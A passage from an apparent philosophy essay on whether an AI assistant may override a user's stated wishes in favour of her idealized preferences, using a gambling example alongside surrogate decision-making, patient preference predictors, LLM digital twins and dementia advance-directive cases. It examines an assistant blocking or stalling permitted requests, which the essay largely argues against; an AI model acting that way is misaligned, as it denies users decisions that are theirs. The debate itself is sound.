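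Even a neutral question can affect what a person prefers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research on how preferences form and conclude that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. They also cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their preference was initially weak or uncertain. If Dana has no firm view and agrees to leave the account closed, agreeing may help create the preference it appears to reveal.

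Yudkowsky was so worried about this kind of influence that he didn't want an AI acting for humanity to argue with people or even show them its reasoning. He thought people should work out their own philosophies, and that the AI should "shut up and help". But if the AI didn't show its reasoning, people would have no explanation to endorse or reject.

A better response is to limit how the assistant explains itself. It can give Dana facts she can check, include the best reasons against its proposal, and ask her once. The limit on asking matters most, because an assistant that could keep asking would sometimes get her agreement just by wearing her down. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people for a judgment in the moment and again once they have seen the consequences. If Dana agreed in June to leave the account closed, the assistant could ask in July whether she was still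 happy with that, and reopen it if she wasn't.

Developers could also test the assistant's explanations on volunteers by having it argue for opposite proposals. If people tended to endorse whichever one it argued for, their agreement would show how persuasive the assistant was but little about what they wanted. Such tests can't remove the assistant's influence, but they could show when Dana's agreement deserves little weight.

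### Preferences that are hard to explain

Some idealized preferences are too distant for a person to endorse. Fred the hunter-gatherer, for example, can't approve the code of a safe AI. Requiring his endorsement would stop an AI from acting on his idealized preference even if the AI had worked it out correctly.

Fred could agree to be taught one step at a time, deciding after each step whether to continue. He could also endorse a source of advice without understanding all the advice. Yudkowsky says he can imagine turning the world over to a volition he couldn't understand, but he would want a reason he could understand. Similarly, a patient who can't follow the pharmacology may have good reason to trust her doctor. Dana might let her assistant manage her pension because it has done well so far and she can take back control whenever she likes.

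This still leaves cases where the AI is right and nobody can see why. Defenders of endorsement have to accept losing the benefit of the AI's judgment in those cases, but they can argue that it is hard to tell an AI with incomprehensible reasons from one with bad reasons. Dana's betting isn't such a case, because the AI could explain its reasoning with a short record of her losses for the year.

### The cost of asking

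Conversations of this kind took about 16 minutes on average in the first of Blair and colleagues' experiments and 18 in the second, and the median participant spent 15 minutes on the moral graph. That is too long for routine tasks such as booking a restaurant.

People may find it worthwhile to answer questions about a standard that the assistant will use many times. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe the social media feed they wanted. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover, and what kinds of posts would be useful or annoying. Of those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the feed based on the interview, and 29 percent preferred the one based on their first description. Others got similar instructions but no interviewer, and their preferences were split almost evenly,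 so the benefit probably came from the questions and not just from a second try.

Popowski and colleagues found no significant mental burden or frustration from the interview. That is encouraging, but people who sign up for a study may be more patient than someone who wants to get on with her evening.

The better reply is that the assistant needs to ask only before departing from what Dana said. It can book the restaurant she named without discussing her values. If she is too busy to talk about betting, it can reopen the account as she asked. The burden of asking therefore mostly limits how much the assistant idealizes. Dana may miss some good corrections as a result, though she could tell it to make certain kinds without asking.

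### Does endorsement need idealizing too?

Dana might reject a good proposal because she is tired, or accept a bad one because she trusts the assistant too much. To correct for such mistakes, the assistant could ask what she would endorse under better conditions, but then someone has to choose those conditions, and Dana might not endorse that choice.

Yudkowsky faces a similar problem, because his AI has to decide what counts as "wiser" before it can imagine a wiser person. He replies that extrapolation has to start from the current self. The AI can ask how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then ask that slightly wiser Fred for a better definition, while tracking how far he has moved from the real Fred.

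With a real person, each step could be an actual conversation. Dana might first agree to see her losses, then to a monthly limit, and a month later to closing the account. But she could accept ten reasonable steps and end up with a result she would never have agreed to. So the assistant should sometimes show her all the steps together and ask whether she is happy with the result.

This still doesn't explain why the actual Dana's answer should count at each step. The best explanation is Enoch's point that consent is a power, so her endorsement gives the assistant permission as well as being evidence of what is good for her. She has to know what she is agreeing to and be in a fit state to decide, but she doesn't have to be wise. The drawback is that the assistant will have to accept some foolish refusals.

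### What the assistant would say to Dana

When Dana asks in June to reopen her betting account, the assistant might remind her that in January she wanted help to stop betting, and tell her how much she lost last year. It could say it suspects she would be happier leaving the account closed, but might be wrong, since she seems calmer now and has money to spare. It would then ask whether to keep the account closed, reopen it with a monthly limit, or reopen it without one.

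If she chooses the limit, the assistant sets it and tells her how to remove it. If she says she isn't sure, she has put her request on hold, and the assistant can leave the account closed until she decides. But it shouldn't treat "I suppose you're right, but open it" as agreement to keep the account closed, because she has accepted its reasoning and still turned down the proposal.

If she still says no, the AI reopens the account straight away. It doesn't ask for a better reason or delay the request while they talk, as Ben-Moshe's internal paternalist might. It also doesn't raise the subject again the next day or quietly drop betting from its suggestions for Saturday. It can speak up if it learns something new, for instance that her rent is due tomorrow and the money in her account won't cover both that and a bet, but once she knows, the decision is hers again.

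The rule is hardest to defend when Dana is sober but desperate at two in the morning and wants to bet the rent. If she understands the risk and refuses to wait, a strict version of the rule requires the assistant to reopen the account, even if she is likely to regret it within hours.

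## Is there one better self, and can it be predicted?

Anyone who would stop Dana from betting her rent at two in the morning is relying on a prediction that she would want to be stopped if she thought it over properly. That can only be true if there is something definite she would want after thinking it over. Even if there is, the assistant has to work it out mostly from records of what she said and did without thinking it over.

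### Different routes to a better self

Full-information theories assume that learning everything relevant would leave Dana in one particular state of mind. Sobel doubted this in an earlier essay, "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). To judge her possible lives, Dana would have to know what each is like from the inside. Descriptions might not be enough, because she might lack the experience needed to understand them. But if she lived the lives one after another, each would affect how she experienced the next. If she had just been through bankruptcy, an evening at the racetrack might frighten her, but if she went to the racetrack first, she might remember it fondly and blame the bankruptcy on bad luck.

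Sobel considers a way around this, in which Dana forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. But she would then remember conflicting judgments, having thought thrift was timid while she was betting and betting was squalid while she was thrifty. She would need a standpoint from which to weigh these judgments, and the memories wouldn't give her one. Sobel also worries that someone with all these memories might look at the actual Dana as we would look at ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the actual Dana would be better off dead. That is a problem for Railton, who needs the advisor to want good things for Dana.

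The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), that how a life looks to someone depends on their character as well as on what they know. To appreciate the pleasure of risk, Dana may need to be so bold that a quiet life would look dull to her. If no single character would let her appreciate every life equally well, the theorist has to choose a character for the informed Dana, and more information won't settle which one.

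The way someone presents the facts can matter too. Brandt wanted people to picture the facts vividly, but David Velleman pointed out in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988) that there are many ways to represent the same fact, and they may move people differently. Suppose Dana lost £4,800 last year. The assistant could accurately represent the loss with a chart, a photograph of the holiday she could have had, or the figure of £13 a day. If the photograph would make her stop and the daily figure wouldn't, there is no single answer to what she would want once she saw the facts.

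Dana won't have full information, but the same problem arises with any more realistic conditions an assistant might imagine for her. The assistant could ask what she would want after a week's rest, a long talk with her sister, or six sessions with a counselor. If the right answer is just whatever the right procedure produces, a designer can't justify picking the counselor by saying that counseling gets the right answer more often. The designer could let Dana pick, which works if she has a view. Asking the idealized Dana to pick is less useful, because she would probably approve of whatever process had shaped her. She would recommend counseling if she had seen a counselor, but she might be just as grateful to professional poker players if she had spent the year with them instead.

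### Where the better selves agree

A defender of idealization can reply that this often doesn't matter. There is no exact height at which a hill becomes a mountain, but Everest is still a mountain. Suppose the assistant considers ten reasonable ways of informing Dana. She decides against betting the rent in all ten, but gives up small bets in only six. The assistant can then say that betting the rent would be a mistake by her own standards, without deciding which of the ten Danas is the real one. Fred's diamond is an extreme case, since almost any way of informing him would lead him to choose box B.

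This is a good reply, but it supports the assistant's case much less than it might seem to. Dana's request in June is mostly about small bets, where the imagined Danas disagree. Going with the majority wouldn't help, because the majority view depends on who drew up the list of ten. If nothing about Dana settles which of these selves speaks for her, someone has to choose among them, and it is hard to see why that should be the assistant. So the indeterminacy strengthens her claim to a veto over the method of idealizing, at least where reasonable methods give different answers.

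The agreement also has to reflect something about Dana. If the assistant prompts the same language model ten times to imagine a wiser Dana, the answers may agree because of how a company trained the model. Even agreement that does reflect her would show only what is better for her, not that she has given permission.

### How well relatives predict patients' wishes

Medicine has the longest record of trying to predict what people would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Researchers can test the factual part only indirectly. They ask a healthy or competent person which treatments she would want in hypothetical illnesses, and separately ask her surrogate to guess her answers.

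*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes a 2006 review that pooled 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those the law would have appointed, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives more detail from the same review: surrogates were right 79 percent of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58 percent of the time about treatment if the patient had dementia. The dementia figure is not far above chance, and doctors often have to rely on surrogates for patients with that condition.

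Some individual studies give slightly more reason to think that talking helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies in which the imagined patient had some cognitive impairment, found a median agreement of 71 percent, with a range from 33 to 100. In one of its studies, surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences with her. In another, listening to the patient talk about her values with a member of the research team helped.

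These percentages can look better than they are. For *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs about treatment after a stroke. In one scenario the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and nothing, and surrogates were right about 96 percent of patients. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes for everyone would have done slightly better. Statisticians correct for this with kappa, which compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

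κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is 0.96. Since 97.5 percent of patients and 97.5 percent of surrogates said yes, pₑ is about 0.951 and kappa is only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. In another scenario about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, so the surrogates did no better than chance.

An assistant that claims to know Dana should face the same comparison. If nine in ten customers never regret reopening a betting account, a program with no information about Dana can be right 90 percent of the time by predicting that nobody will regret it.

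### Predicting patients' wishes from data

Since relatives do so poorly, a computer might do as well with much less knowledge of the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule that treated every patient alike. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance that she would then be able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time, and surrogates who knew the patient were right 78.4 percent of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68 percent.

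Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". It would use data from a large survey on how people's treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age and sex to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed predicting an individual patient's preferences by further training a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most women like her would refuse it, while her own writing might suggest that she would accept it.

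The 2006 review found that relatives were right 68 percent of the time overall, so Earp and colleagues set the bar too low when they say that relatives' accuracy "seems to hover around chance" and that a predictor would only have to be somewhat better than that to be useful. A later paper, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), reports that another group has built a similar prototype with different machine-learning methods, and that it was right up to 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as relatives. Earp and colleagues didn't yet have a finished, tested prototype of their own version.

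### Does a correct prediction respect the patient?

Some critics would object to a predictor even if it predicted patients' choices far better than relatives do. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states the usual objection to the survey-based version, that decisions about a patient should reflect her own values and not how people of her age, race or income tend to choose. Stephen John went further, arguing that others should decide for her only on grounds that she took into account herself, or would have. For example, a 26-year-old woman might well refuse tube feeding, but not because most women her age refuse it.

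In a 2021 article, E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler reviewed the objections from autonomy and found no reason in them to reject the predictor. According to Earp and colleagues, they argue that predictors help most when there is no other feasible way to learn what the patient wanted, and that doctors can use one to inform the family without replacing them. They also cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Earp and colleagues add that we don't hold relatives to John's standard. If a husband correctly remembers that his wife would refuse a ventilator, few people would say he disrespected her just because he never understood why.

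Mainz (2023), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, accepts that Jardas and his colleagues convincingly answered the objections they considered, but raises another. People also have preferences about how others find out what they want. A patient might hate the idea of a computer inferring her wishes from her demographic group, even if it got them right. Mainz considers this objection at least as strong as the ones they discuss, but allows that other reasons could outweigh it.

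Earp and colleagues would answer the objection by making the predictor voluntary and letting people exclude sources such as social media. They also suggest that the predictor might infer a patient's preferences about the process from her data. That seems a mistake when she may object to the process itself. For example, if she doesn't want a computer to read her emails, a computer that reads them to learn this has already done what she objects to.

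Relatives also have views about the process. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. But a common theme was that surrogates should choose how the decision is made, whatever the patient would have preferred. So even a patient with clear views about the process might need someone to enforce them.

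The value of prediction for autonomy depends on what we want autonomy to be. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, uses a distinction close to Enoch's. A better predictor serves autonomy if autonomy means that treatment fits the patient's preferences, but neither a predictor nor a relative serves it if it means that the patient decides. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* similarly distinguishes a reconstruction of what a patient probably prefers from something she has thought about and authorized.

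For a patient in a coma, a reconstruction may be the best anyone can do, because nobody can ask the patient. That is the main defense of the predictor, and it doesn't apply to Dana, who is awake and can decide. Mainz's objection still applies to her. If she tells her assistant not to infer what she wants from her spending, it doesn't need to guess her preferences about the process.

### Digital twins

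Researchers have begun to build "digital twins", language models given detailed information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then tested whether a twin could predict survey answers it hadn't seen. They have since updated the paper with a much newer model.

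Twins given both the interviews and the other survey answers were right 72.8 percent of the time. Twins given only demographic facts were right 60.4 percent of the time, hardly better than the 59.3 percent from always guessing the most common answer. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time. So detailed knowledge of a person clearly helped, and the best twins' accuracy was not far below people's own consistency.

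Results of this kind are easy to misread. An earlier version of the study reported about 85 percent, which was the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. Earp and colleagues suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. It would be, but the twins were right less often than that. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement? (2026)* reports a similar gap for another set of twins, built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They were 71.7 percent accurate, which was 87.7 percent of the human benchmark.

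Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put that second set of twins through a harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, on topics from privacy to luxury goods, and compared the participants' answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin's answer of 6 would score 0.833 if the person answered 5. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and one given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

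Nearly all of the twins' advantage over random answers therefore came from knowing how people in general respond. The twins were somewhat better than the demographic version at telling people apart, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was still weak, at about 0.20 for a typical question compared with 0.15 for the demographic version. Park and colleagues' results are more encouraging, perhaps because their study used a newer model and richer interviews, or because opinions on politics and religion are easier to predict than reactions to something new.

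The economic games are probably the closest of these tests to Dana's situation, since they involved real money. The interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions in these games. The best-informed twins had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for the demographic twins and 0.21 for people retaking the games. The twins also behaved more like textbook rational agents than the participants did. Peng and colleagues found the same tendency in their twins.

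Suppose Dana's twin declines a bet that she would have taken. The twin may have declined because language models tend to make people look more rational than they are, and it might have declined the bet for anyone. An assistant trying to idealize Dana's preferences could mistake this bias for her wiser self.

Twins may also do worse with unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The posts didn't reliably improve the answers. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait, and often gave middling answers for people near the extremes. The models were older ones, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so current ones may do better. But if Dana enjoys risk far more than most people, her assistant should be wary of a prediction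 that makes her sound average.

### Preferences that won't keep still

Some of these errors come from the people rather than the models. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people change their answers to the same moral question. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They knew eight facts about each patient, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had been waiting and how much they used to drink.

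Each session had 60 of these choices. Six pairs of patients appeared twice, with the details in a different order so that people wouldn't recognize them. The analysis covered 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs between 6 and 20 percent of the time. They answered more consistently when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient than when the facts were evenly split.

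The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the person seemed to weigh the facts differently from one session to the next. They found 147 people who were relatively stable both in their answers and in how they weighed the facts, and 153 who were relatively unstable in both. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. Predictions for that group also tended to get worse over time.

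Some participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that AI developers often can't tell from a record of choices which happened, and will have to ask people for their reasons.

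The study lasted only days and used imaginary patients, so it can't show how much people change their minds over months about their own lives. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most seriously ill patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30 percent changed unpredictably.

Dana wanted to stop in January and wants to start again in June. The assistant can tell from her records that she changed her mind, but it would probably have to ask her whether she learned something, got bored or had a bad week.

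### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose people send an assistant 1,000 requests, such as to reopen a betting account, and would later regret 100 of them. The assistant predicts correctly for 80 percent of the requests people would regret and 80 percent of those they wouldn't. It blocks every request it expects someone to regret.

The predictor blocks 80 of the 100 regrettable requests, but it also blocks a fifth of the other 900, or 180. So 69 percent of its 260 blocks are wrong, even though it is right 80 percent of the time.

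If a is the predictor's accuracy on both kinds of request and b is the share that people would regret (the base rate), the share of blocks that are wrong is

(1 − a)(1 − b) / [(1 − a)(1 − b) + ab].

With a fixed at 80 percent, the result depends heavily on b:

| Requests people would regret, out of 1,000 | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 96% |
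| 50 | 40 | 190 | 83% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 20% |

The predictor blocks more requests correctly than wrongly only if a is greater than 1 − b. If people would regret one request in ten, it has to be more than 90 percent accurate, and if they would regret one in a hundred, more than 99 percent. None of the relatives, predictors or twins above came near either level on average, though they were predicting answers to surveys and medical questions, not regret.

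An assistant could do better by intervening only where regret is common. Among people who once asked for help to stop betting and now want to bet their rent in the middle of the night, perhaps half would regret it. The same predictor would then be wrong in only a fifth of the cases where it blocked a bet. But it might not stay 80 percent accurate within that group. If its predictions had relied mainly on whether people had asked for help to stop, that information would no longer be useful, because everyone in the group has asked.

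These counts show why a veto is useful even with a fairly good predictor. If the assistant asks "are you sure?" instead of blocking, the 180 people it was wrong about can correct it in a few seconds, though some of the other 80 will also go ahead and regret it. The counts alone don't settle whether blocking is worthwhile, because losing a home is much worse than missing a bet.

### Predicting what someone would want after reflection

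The accuracy figures for surrogates, predictors and twins all measure how well a prediction matches an answer that someone actually gave. That person's idealized preference may differ from every answer she has given. A perfect predictor of Dana's behavior would predict that she will ask at two in the morning to bet the rent. An assistant couldn't use that prediction to work out whether she would ask for it after thinking it over.

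Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, make this distinction for patients. They think surrogates should choose whatever best promotes the life the patient valued, which is usually, but not always, what the patient would have chosen. If a patient regularly misjudged probabilities, the surrogate has no reason to do the same. Earp and colleagues agree, and say their predictor should aim at a patient's deeper values, not at what the patient would have chosen out of fear or weakness of will.

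This makes the predictor much harder to test. If it correctly detects that a patient's stated choice rests on a bias and recommends something else, the usual studies would count that as a mistake, because they score predictions against stated choices. The prototype's 70.6 percent therefore doesn't measure how well it finds anyone's deeper values.

Earp and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to prove any such prediction right to everyone's satisfaction. The patient may have left no record of what she thought, and nobody can ask her now. She may die without recovering, and if she does recover, the illness may have changed what she wants. They point out that relatives' judgments have the same problem, and they propose comparing the methods on competent people and on patients who are close to losing capacity. That seems a sensible way to choose between a computer's prediction and a relative's,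 but it gives little reason to let either overrule a patient who can still speak for herself.

The assistant could run a better test with Dana by recording its prediction, showing her last year's figures, waiting a week and then asking what she wants. If it did this with many people and was usually right, it would have evidence that it can predict what people want after a week with the figures, but not what they would want after six months with a counselor. The most distant idealizations can't be tested this way, because nobody can produce the Dana who has had years of education and ask her.

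Regret is easier to measure, since the assistant can let people place their bets and ask them in August whether they regret it. But when it blocks a request, it can't find out whether the person would have regretted the bet. An assistant that trusts its predictions more will block more requests, and so it can check fewer of those predictions.

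## May an earlier self overrule a later one?

An assistant that keeps Dana's account closed can rely on her January message as well as on predictions. The message came from Dana as she actually was in January, not from an imagined version of her. If an earlier self may overrule a later one, that message could give the assistant Dana's own authority to refuse her in June.

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient leaves an advance directive, loses the ability to decide, and then seems to want something else. The usual rule is to follow the directive. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule arose in law for conditions such as a persistent vegetative state, in which the patient has no new interests that could conflict with her old ones. A patient with dementia may have many such interests.

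### Margo's directive

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and seemed to read her mystery novel in random order, and he thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked readers to suppose that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Dworkin thought that if she then needed such treatment, her doctors should follow the directive and let her die.

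Dworkin argued partly from autonomy. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, explains that Dworkin thought we respect people's decisions to protect their capacity to live by their own sense of what matters, not because they know best what is good for them. We let people smoke, for example, even when we are fairly sure they are harming themselves. Margo last used that capacity to write her directive. She no longer has it, so Dworkin thought that overruling her present wishes would not violate her autonomy.

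Dworkin also argued that following Margo's directive would be good for her. He distinguished experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, in having the things one values come about. There is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she wanted as a child if she would no longer enjoy them. But if a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's pleasure in painting is experiential, while her wish not to end her life with dementia is critical. Dworkin thought she still had that critical interest, though she could no longer understand it, and that it should take priority.

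Dworkin had also argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The two positions are consistent because Margo signed a directive, whereas the owner of the painting never agreed to sell. The argument from autonomy therefore gives real directives an authority that predictions lack. The argument from Margo's good does not, because an assistant could claim to have inferred someone's critical interests from her emails.

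Even Dworkin gave the earlier self only limited power. He thought a patient's old instructions should govern her only if she had lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, not just the ability to make one complicated medical decision. If Margo had changed her mind while still competent, he would have had no directive to defend.

### What Margo can still want

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so it should serve the patient as she is now. Dresser also doubted that most people have the kind of life plan Dworkin described, since many take life a day at a time. Someone who signs a directive while healthy also doesn't know what dementia will be like for her or which treatments will be available.

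Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, reply that people can learn much about dementia from relatives who have it. Many also fear losing their minds more than being miserable. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom they quote, says that being happy with the Teletubbies would be the culmination of the horror. Telling him he would be content gives him no reason to change his directive. So Dresser's point about ignorance is much stronger against a directive written by someone who expected dementia to be agony than against one written by den Hartogh.

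English law draws a similar line. According to Pattinson's *Advance Refusals and the Personal Identity Objection*, an advance refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person didn't anticipate her present circumstances and would have decided differently if she had.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks Dworkin conflated the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values in a complicated world. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still believe that family matters but be too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks such a patient keeps her authority and needs someone else to do the planning. If she once prized independence above everything and now cares most about her children, her surrogate should go by what she cares about now.

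Jaworska doesn't count every want as a value. According to Carter, Jaworska thinks a patient values something if the patient believes she is right to care about it, if it affects her sense of her own worth, and if she wants it to happen whether or not she will experience it. It isn't clear that Margo's painting meets these conditions. Seana Shiffrin sets a lower standard in her reply to Dworkin, and Margo would probably meet it. Shiffrin argues that the ability to make choices, and so control one's own experience, deserves protection even without settled values behind it.

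A more radical objection is that the woman who signed the directive no longer exists. Dresser draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as continuing memories and character. If dementia destroys enough of that connection, following the directive means letting one person decide whether another gets treatment. Allen Buchanan accepted this objection for as long as the patient is still a person. He and Dan Brock thought that once she isn't, the earlier self has something like a property right over what happens to her successor, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses.

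In an example from Pattinson, Evan, a lifelong vegan, signs a refusal of any animal heart valve. A brain injury then wipes out his memory, and the patient, now called Eve, eats meat, exercises a lot and wants an animal valve because a mechanical one would limit her. Under English law, Eve can have it because she is competent and her decision replaces the old one, whether or not she and Evan are the same person. She would still owe Evan's debts and answer for his crimes, which would be hard to explain if her right to choose rested on being a different person.

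Carter tries to settle Margo's case without appealing to identity. She uses the philosopher John Christman's account of authenticity, under which a preference is a person's own unless they would deeply repudiate it on reflection. Dworkin's account seems to require that a preference fit the story of a whole life, and Carter thinks this makes ordinary change look like betrayal. For example, she now thinks her band was bad, but at eighteen she was sure her life would be incomplete without a career in music.

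Carter therefore asks what today's Margo would think if she could reflect on her situation while still having dementia. Margo has been content day after day, so Carter thinks she would be more alienated from the directive than from her wish to go on living. For that reason, Carter thinks her doctors should treat her. The directive would still count on matters where nothing suggests she has changed. For example, if Margo had also refused resuscitation because it breaks ribs and rarely works in frail people, her doctors should respect that.

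This is more humane than Dworkin's verdict, but it too relies on an idealized preference. Nobody can talk to a Margo who has dementia and can reflect on it, so the doctor has to imagine her and decide which of her impairments to leave out. When a delirious Jehovah's Witness begs for a transfusion, Carter asks what he would want without the delirium. She doesn't ask what Margo would want without dementia, because the dementia is permanent. It is unclear why being permanent should give an impairment more authority. A better reason to treat Margo is that she seems to enjoy her life, which her doctors can observe.

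### Mrs. Cornel

Courts considered these arguments in a Dutch case. The patient, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs. Cornel, had watched her mother spend twelve years in an institution with dementia. In 2012, after her own diagnosis of Alzheimer's, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she was "still passably conscious" and could no longer live at home with her husband. She definitely didn't want to go into a home for people with dementia. In January 2015 she replaced the sentence about timing with a request for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right".

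Mrs. Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016, against her expressed will. She was calm on most mornings, but cried a lot, hit and bit the staff, and banged on doors at night looking for her husband. She told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when the geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked whether to help her die, she looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs. Cornel never said yes.

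Arends consulted two independent doctors, the care team and the family, who all agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably and couldn't decide for herself. On the day, Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. Mrs. Cornel half rose while Arends was injecting the drug that would put her in a coma. Wijsbek and Nys write that her son-in-law gently laid her back. In *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, Buijsen reports the review committee's finding that her family helped to hold her down.

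Arends became the first doctor prosecuted under the Dutch euthanasia law of 2002. Five bodies ruled on what she had done.

| Body | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | Arends had not met the legal standard of care |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand |
| Central disciplinary board | Reduced to a warning |
| District court, 2019 | Acquitted |
| Supreme Court, 2020 | Upheld the acquittal and quashed the warning |

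The committee thought that the two versions of the directive conflicted and that a doctor should be cautious when the result is irreversible. It also thought Arends should have stopped when Mrs. Cornel tried to sit up. The regional board objected that Arends hadn't even tried to discuss her plan with her patient.

The district court replied that if Mrs. Cornel had wanted euthanasia only while she could still choose the moment, her directive would have been pointless. Wijsbek and Nys think she changed the wording because a geriatrician had told her that patients had to confirm their wish at the end, which the Dutch medical association still required in 2015. Buijsen considers her reason a mystery, because no appeal court re-examined the facts.

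The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) said in its summary that doctors may interpret a written request in light of the circumstances as well as its wording. What a patient later says or does can block euthanasia if it shows that her condition isn't the one she described. But Buijsen notes that the court wouldn't automatically treat such statements as withdrawing the request once advanced dementia had left her unable to form a will on the matter. Carl, the confused patient in Groll's example, is in this situation. Mrs. Cornel's doctor had to weigh her words as evidence, but she had no veto. *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) reports that the review committees relaxed their guidance to match later that year.

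Buijsen thinks the court failed to justify its reading. The statute applies to patients who are no longer capable of "expressing" their will. Taken literally, that covers only someone in a deep coma. Mrs. Cornel was expressing something, even if she didn't understand the question. He also finds it incomprehensible that neither judgment mentions the right to life or the right to private life.

Wijsbek and Nys defend the result by arguing that Mrs. Cornel, unlike Margo, was suffering. Following her directive also served her present welfare, so nobody had to choose between them. They admit that a contented patient with the same directive would leave her doctor in a painful dilemma. They also distinguish killing from withholding treatment. No patient has a right to have a doctor kill her, so a doctor who declines doesn't violate her autonomy, but a doctor who treats her against her earlier refusal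 does.

That is a reasonable defense of the verdict, but I would put less weight on the agreement than they do.

 A person can suffer badly and still not want to die yet, and "not yet" was roughly what Mrs. Cornel kept answering.

Vague wording can also defeat a directive. AB, a 43-year-old Englishman, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if a bad brain injury left him with permanent disabilities and no quality of life. Martin (2025), who watched one of the hearings, reports that he then had a bad brain injury and the hospital trust went on treating him. She relays another observer's report that the trust had argued at an earlier hearing that he might still recover some quality of life. In June 2025 a judge ruled that the refusal met the legal tests, though his family still disputed that the signature was genuine or freely given. The judge also said that if a refusal is valid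 and applies, neither the family's wishes nor the doctors' opinion of its wisdom can override it. AB's fiancée had taken the matter to court, and the trust apologized for not doing so itself.

### How tightly people want to bind themselves

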